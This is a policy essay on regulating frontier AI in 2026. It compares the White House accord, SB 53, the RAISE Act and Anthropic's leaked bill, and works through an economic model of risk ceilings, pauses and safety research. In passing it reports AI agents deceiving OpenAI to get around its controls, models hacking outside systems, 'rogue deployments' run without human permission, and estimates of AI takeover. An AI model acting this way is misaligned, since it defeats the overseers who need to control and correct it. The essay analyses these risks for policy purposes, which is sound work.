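On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. President Trump called the accord "morally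 binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

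| | Who must produce evidence | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk | No power to block a model; fines of up to $1 million for failing to report, making false statements or breaking the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act | The developer | The public sees frameworks; the state receives incident reports | No power to block a model; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to report or making false statements |
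| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | The company should fix the problem, but no law requires it |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government, if it wants to block a model | The court | The court can block the model if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |

None of the four makes a developer prove that its model is safe. They also interact more than the table suggests. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework, so if a company wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework, California could enforce the audit, at least until the company published a revision. A federal government that had to prove imminent danger in court would need the kind of information that the state laws collect. If Anthropic's bill overrode those laws without replacing their reporting duties, it would weaken the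 power it gives the government to block models.

The definition of a reportable incident also needs revising. Under SB 53, most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California could demand a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue for months over whether the attack met that test. In their 2025 *Science* article, Bommasani and colleagues had already noted that there were no precise standards for who must report, what counts as an incident and who needs to know about it.

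To speed up the supply of evidence, the article also recommends that governments encourage testing before release, and that companies and testers disclose the conditions, such as who paid, how long the testers had and whether they could publish unfavorable results. OpenAI's pilots now do some of this. The article also calls for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Testing for misuse often means getting around a model's safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service, so a researcher who finds a fault may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Neither state law offers this protection. It would cost little and would bring in far more investigators than companies can host.

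Some companies would rather set the rules together. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed forming such a body to test models before release. Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese companies test each other's models.

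FINRA can fine and expel brokers because federal law requires most of them to join. A voluntary AI body would have no such power over a company that left. It could still develop shared tests, but if Cotra is right that nobody yet knows which practices work, it should treat its early standards as provisional. Otherwise companies might use standards based on current habits to argue against stricter rules.

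### Could gathering evidence become an excuse for not acting?

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that others have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as the tobacco industry did. Something similar can happen in AI without anyone acting in bad faith. On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company already had some of the evidence it needed, and another evaluator might only have produced more.

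Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Testers also need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks outside the company, and a duty on the company to fix what they find. Without these, evaluation may become a "checkbox exercise".

Decision theory supports Bogen's point. In the earlier example, a perfect test was worth up to about half the cost of a needless halt, but only because the regulator would stop any model that failed it. If the chance that anyone will act on a failure is one in five, the test is worth a fifth as much. If nobody will act, the test has no value for that decision, although it may improve later ones.

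Cotra wants evidence in addition to caution, and says that companies should keep slowing down on their own when safety requires it. Casper and colleagues also favoured process rules partly because such rules would make later limits on AI better informed. Neither approach guarantees that anyone will act on the evidence, so a law that requires evidence should also specify in advance what action the findings would require.

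The difficulty is that penalising only alarming results gives companies a reason to run fewer tests and write less down. A regulator could reduce this problem by penalising missing evidence at least as heavily. For example, if a company refused an evaluator's request for monitoring records, the regulator could assume that the monitors did not work and require extra safeguards until the company showed otherwise. The company would then gain from investigating whenever it expected the results to be better than the regulator's assumption. Transluce plans to publish the requests that OpenAI declines, which would give a regulator the information to apply such a rule.

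### Can investigators keep up with new models?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Evaluators work faster than legislatures, but often still too slowly. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came 16 weeks after 15 July, and an early warning loses much of its value when the outside check on it takes that long.

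Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI will end in about March 2027. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November, so a model that Apollo examines at the start could be two versions behind by the end. As with the laboratory trials in biology, a bad result would probably still apply to the newer models, but a good one might not.

Embedding evaluators in a company can shorten the delay, because they already have passes, computers and an understanding of its systems when each assessment begins. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's October research five days after the month ended. But it was judging the pace of research, which it could do from records and interviews. Searching a large training run for rare misbehaviour may take much longer, however good the access is.

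Another answer is to assess the company instead of each model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. A company's monitoring and security probably change more slowly than its models, so findings about them should last longer. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so this approach would also let it compare companies.

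AI agents can become more capable abruptly, so a monitor that could catch every agent in March may miss a more capable one in June, even if the monitor hasn't changed. A periodic assessment therefore needs an expiry condition as well as an expiry date. The evaluators could name the abilities that would invalidate their conclusions, and the company could test for those abilities every week and call the evaluators back if one appeared. If the evaluators could not return before the company wanted to use the new model, someone would have to decide whether the company must wait.

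## Which assumptions about risk and progress decide between the policies?

Whether a company should have to wait for its evaluators depends partly on what the wait would achieve. A long delay may be worthwhile if researchers would use it to prevent a likely catastrophe, but even a short one could do harm if they would learn little while a less careful rival took the lead. People who agree that nobody can yet show a frontier model to be safe still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is if development continues at full speed, how fast capabilities will grow, how much safety research reduces the danger, whether that research needs stronger models, and how far behind the rivals are.

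*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines these quantities in an economic model of a regulator who makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the hazard rate, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI) given that none has happened yet. The second is a deadline, which requires each level of capability to arrive within a set number of months of when it would have arrived at full speed. The allowed delay represents a country's lead over a rival, because a country that delays for longer than its lead will fall behind.

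The model's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" when illustrating a monthly risk limit. As before, takeoff (the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts) lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk, which regulation could cut to about 40%. These are one group's judgements, and nobody has measured any of them, so the model's results depend on whether they are right.

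### Danger from standing still and from moving forward

The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives an overall probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12 and gives a probability of about 11%. For the probability to be 75%, e⁻ᴴ must be one quarter, so *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given ability, and it builds up while the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long that takes.

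Suppose, with invented numbers, that operating a model adds 0.005 to the cumulative hazard each month, and that advancing to its successor adds 0.03 however long that takes. If the company takes ten months, the total is 0.08 and the risk is about 7.7%. If it takes 20 months, the total is 0.13 and the risk is about 12.2%, because the company operates the first model for longer and the hazard from advancing stays the same. Slowing down reduces the risk only if something done in the extra months lowers the hazard by more than the extra operation adds.

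### How capability and safety knowledge grow

In the model, that something is safety research. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In words, the equations are:

- speed of capability growth = research ability of the current model × √(computing power used for capability research)
- monthly growth in safety knowledge = productivity of safety research × effort put into it
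- hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability growth) × e⁻ˢ

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* grows by ln 2, or about 0.69. Knowledge gained on one model is also assumed to protect every later model, and this assumption matters a great deal.

The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power, so quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and the model at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as the one at the start with the same computing power. Capabilities therefore rise slowly for a year and then rapidly. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months.

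Safety research has steeper diminishing returns. If a company puts all its computing power into safety research instead of the usual 5%, it uses 20 times as much but learns only about 2.7 times as fast.

Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan chooses a value by assuming that the fall in risk from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. This implies that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The assumption is rough because the AI Futures Project was describing a system of risk assessments, not a pause. Gan calls the 8.3% figure the fitted productivity and then asks what happens if the true value is lower.

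### Can a regulator keep both promises?

In the main example, the ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company would need to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, because takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12. If safety research were only half as productive, gaining the same knowledge would take 34 months, and the company would miss the deadline. To finish in time, the company needs at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, of the fitted productivity. At that level, a month of research at the usual effort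 would remove about 4.8% of later hazard.

No rule can meet both promises below 0.57. A rule might still fail above that value, because the calculation assumes that every chip goes to safety and none to developing the final model.

Gan therefore looks for a policy that does work, and calls it "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company stops developing stronger models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, but a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the company can use the other seven eighths for safety.

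Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. Full speed leaves a 75% risk at the fitted productivity, where learn-then-replay would leave only 2%, so comparing 8% with 75% slightly understates the policy's advantage. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, it is not known whether the policy keeps both promises.

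The 13% looks small because most of the five-year value comes near the end. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. If a regulator were sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a milder version would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then keep serving some customers, who would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

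The risk depends more on how a company meets the ceiling than on the ceiling itself. The company could instead develop at full speed until the hazard reached the limit, then slow down only enough to stay below it. At the fitted productivity, this also uses 12 months of delay and keeps both promises, but it leaves a 64.5% risk of catastrophe because the company does much of its extra safety research late, when it is already operating dangerous models and there is less future hazard to reduce. A monthly ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to, since a hazard of 4.9% a month adds up to a 45% risk over a year.

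### How likely is a catastrophe at full speed?

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. Rerunning the model with 25%, 10% and 5% leaves the minimum productivity at 0.57, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

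A regulator might instead decide on a tolerable hazard first and keep to it. If the full-speed risk were 5%, the hazard would peak at about 4.4% a month, below the original ceiling, so gradual deployment would need no slowdown. If the risk were 10%, the ceiling would require a slowdown only near the end.

A low estimate of the risk supports full speed only if it is very low, if safety research is much less productive than the fitted value implies, or if AI's benefits are much larger than the earlier rough estimate of medical benefits. The pause that reduces a 75% risk to 40% removes about 63% of the cumulative hazard. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower a 5% risk by about 3.1 percentage points. By the medical estimate, a year's delay loses as many lives as 0.25 points of extinction risk, so the pause would still be well worthwhile if losing control meant extinction. With the superforecasters'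 0.38%, the pause would lower the risk by about 0.24 points, and the lives saved and lost would be nearly equal.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a far more urgent warning than those in the surveys. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he invented the method of training AI on human feedback, and has recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

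Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. Together, these estimates imply that the average monthly hazard would nearly triple, from about 0.9% in the first year to 2.4% in the next two.

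Both averages are below the ceiling in Gan's example. The periods differ, since Gan's starts only when AI can fully automate coding, but anyone as worried as Christiano would presumably want a much lower ceiling. Cutting the ceiling to a tenth would require another 3.3 halvings, which would raise the minimum learning time from 17 months to 27 and the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.90.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If a takeover within the year would require such a system, the two estimates imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once one exists. That is well below the 75% in Gan's scenario, so much of Christiano's urgency comes from expecting the danger soon. These are one expert's judgements, and the poor record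 of extinction forecasts is a reason not to base a policy on them alone.

Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. The model supports this objection. The same technology carries a 75% risk under one allocation of computing power and a 2% risk under another, though only if safety research is as effective as the fitted value implies.

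### How fast will capabilities grow?

A faster takeoff leaves less time for learning. Refitting the equations to a nine-month takeoff, with the original ceiling and 12 months of allowed delay, raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to about 0.72. The company would need slightly less knowledge than before but would have only 21 months to produce it.

Gan tests a 36-month takeoff, and the minimum falls to 0.50 even with a stricter ceiling. But under learn-then-replay, customers then lose 43% of five-year value instead of 13%, because they would wait 48 of the 60 months for any service. Slow progress therefore makes both promises easier to keep, but it also makes a total halt less attractive than a slowdown that lets companies keep serving customers. Fast progress favours stopping before the surge begins.

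Current evidence does not settle which is more likely. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast as it used to, while broader measures of ability have accelerated much less. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Christiano expects AI itself to speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's published takeoff forecasts, which Gan cites, have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A policy designed around the medians might have to last many times longer than planned.

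### How much does safety research achieve?

Gan compares four of the pacing rules already discussed, varying the assumptions about safety research. The rules are minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety, a monthly ceiling that slows a company only when it reaches the limit, and a requirement to do research with older models (about 21 months old in the main scenario). Gan adjusts each rule to allow 12 months of delay and keeps the risk at full speed at 75%.

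The table gives the change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Assumption about safety research | Minimum shares | Early pause for safety | Monthly ceiling | Older models for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted productivity | −58.6 | −54.8 | −10.5 | −6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | −15.3 | −20.8 | +24.5 | +12.1 |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | −63.2 | −55.3 | −65.0 | −18.9 |
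| Half of knowledge carries over to the final model | −47.2 | −41.9 | +1.9 | +0.1 |

Rules that start early are the better choice when safety research is weak. The ceiling and the restriction to older models both add most of their delay late in takeoff, when companies are operating dangerous models. If researchers learn little in those months, the added risk from operating those models for longer outweighs the benefit of the research. Minimum shares and the early pause lowered the risk in all ten versions of the technology, while the ceiling's effect ranged from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74.

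The result for the ceiling depends partly on Gan's choice to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, which assumes that weaker research doesn't make full speed any more dangerous. If it does, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the original ceiling reduces that to 88.1%. But the company would then need 33 months of delay, so the regulator would still break the other promise.

If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the restriction to older models would raise it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the company would later pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster. The AI Futures Project considers much the same effect dangerous, warning that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff if an international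 agreement collapsed. The two disagree because Gan assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the benefit of the pause could disappear.

In this scenario, even a permanent halt would not be safe if companies kept using AI that could fully automate coding. Staying at that level carries a risk, called the state hazard, of about 0.24% a month. After 49 years without useful safety research, the total risk would reach 75%, the same as for takeoff at full speed. Someone who expects safety research to fail therefore has a reason to stop before AI reaches that level.

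#### A year or two, or many years?

No experiment has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so regulators have only opinions to rely on. For example, Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks researchers need many years.

Gan's equations can convert these opinions into assumptions about productivity. Suppose a company halts development at the start of takeoff, does safety research, and then resumes development as it would have proceeded without the halt. The table shows how long the halt would have to last to reduce a 75% risk to 5%.

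| Productivity of safety research | All computing power on safety | Usual 5% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 15 months | 47 months |
| Half the fitted value | 32 months | No halt is long enough |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 81 months | No halt is long enough |

In the last two rows, the usual effort never succeeds because the existing model's state hazard adds up to more than a 5% risk before the research can reduce it enough.

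Amodei's figure of a year or two is plausible at the fitted productivity if companies devote nearly everything to safety. At a quarter of that productivity, the halt would have to last almost seven years, which is closer to Lifland's view. The two may also disagree less than they seem to, since Amodei was writing about a large reduction in risk and Lifland about a very small remaining risk. But neither has said how much safety progress a month of research produces, so a regulator can't tell who is right.

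The calculation also implies that a short delay reduces risk only slightly. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Even if each wait delayed development by its full length, 84 days of research at the usual effort would reduce a 75% risk only to about 67%. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step", and a reader who thinks the full-speed risk is 5% may find it adequate.

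### Does safety research need stronger models?

If researchers can learn most of what they need from today's models, the best time to stop is now. If they need stronger models, an early halt uses up time that would be more valuable later. The case for continuing until AI is about to become dangerous and then stopping together depends on researchers needing those stronger models.

In Gan's model, a long wait before pausing is worthwhile only if productivity rises during takeoff and some knowledge also becomes useless. When productivity is constant and all knowledge carries over, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the risk by 60 points, and no later pause does better. If only productivity changes, tripling during takeoff, starting at once is still best. If productivity stays constant but half the knowledge becomes useless by the end of takeoff, the best time to start moves to month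 2, but the gain is negligible. If both happen, the best time to start is month 9, and the pause cuts the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

Waiting can therefore gain about three points in this scenario, but waiting too long can lose far more. When productivity is constant and all knowledge carries over, a pause for safety research raises the total risk if it begins after about month 17 of the 18. A company that planned to stop in month 9 would need to know how far through the 18 months it was, and nobody has been through such a period before. Because the surge comes near the end, a company that misjudged its position by a few months could stop after most of the danger had already passed.

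A ceiling can restrict the timing further. If knowledge fades and productivity rises, no 12-month pause of this kind satisfies the original ceiling. Tripling the ceiling to 15% a month allows a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, the company would learn too little that will still protect the final model, and after then it would already have exceeded the ceiling.

The need for stronger models also weakens the case for learn-then-replay. If only half the knowledge carries over, the policy requires 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69 times. But the comparison of rules shows that if productivity triples during takeoff, the monthly ceiling becomes slightly better than minimum shares, because it concentrates delay in the months when research is most useful. Evidence that safety research improves quickly as models improve would most strengthen the case for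 risk-based pacing.

According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve. Amodei considers current models a "gold mine" of insight. In Gan's terms, this is a reason to put far more computing power into safety now, but it doesn't show that lessons from current models will apply to much stronger ones.

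Researchers could test whether a safety method's protection fades by developing the method on one generation of models, leaving it unchanged, and measuring how much misconduct it prevents in the next two. If it prevented 80% of misconduct at first and 40% two generations later, it would have lost half its protection. A few such results would help a regulator choose between stopping early and stopping late, though they would not measure how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard.

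### How far behind are the rivals?

A country's lead over its rivals determines how long it can delay without losing that lead. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, rather than the present US lead of four to eight months. With the same ceiling, changing only the allowed delay gives these minimum values, as fractions of the fitted productivity.

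| Allowed delay | Below this, no rule keeps both promises | From here, learn-then-replay does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With a lead of only four months, learn-then-replay fails even if safety research is as productive as the fitted estimate, so a regulator would have to accept a higher risk or a longer delay. With 24 months, it works even if safety research is only about half as productive as expected. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules can gain at most a year or so, while international agreements could gain years and potentially decades. A short lead therefore makes an agreement with China more valuable, because a country acting alone could impose little more than short waits.

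The lead depends partly on policy. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls on chips and from training its models on the output of American ones. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. In the table, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 0.82 with an 8-month lead, but only 0.48 with a 24-month lead. A longer lead lowers the risk only if companies use the extra time to work on safety.

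A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the model. According to Patel, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and American companies couldn't slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This halt would have a clearer end than one that lasts until the science matures, because outsiders can test a company's defences by attacking them. It might still be long, since RAND considers protection against the most capable states impossible for now.
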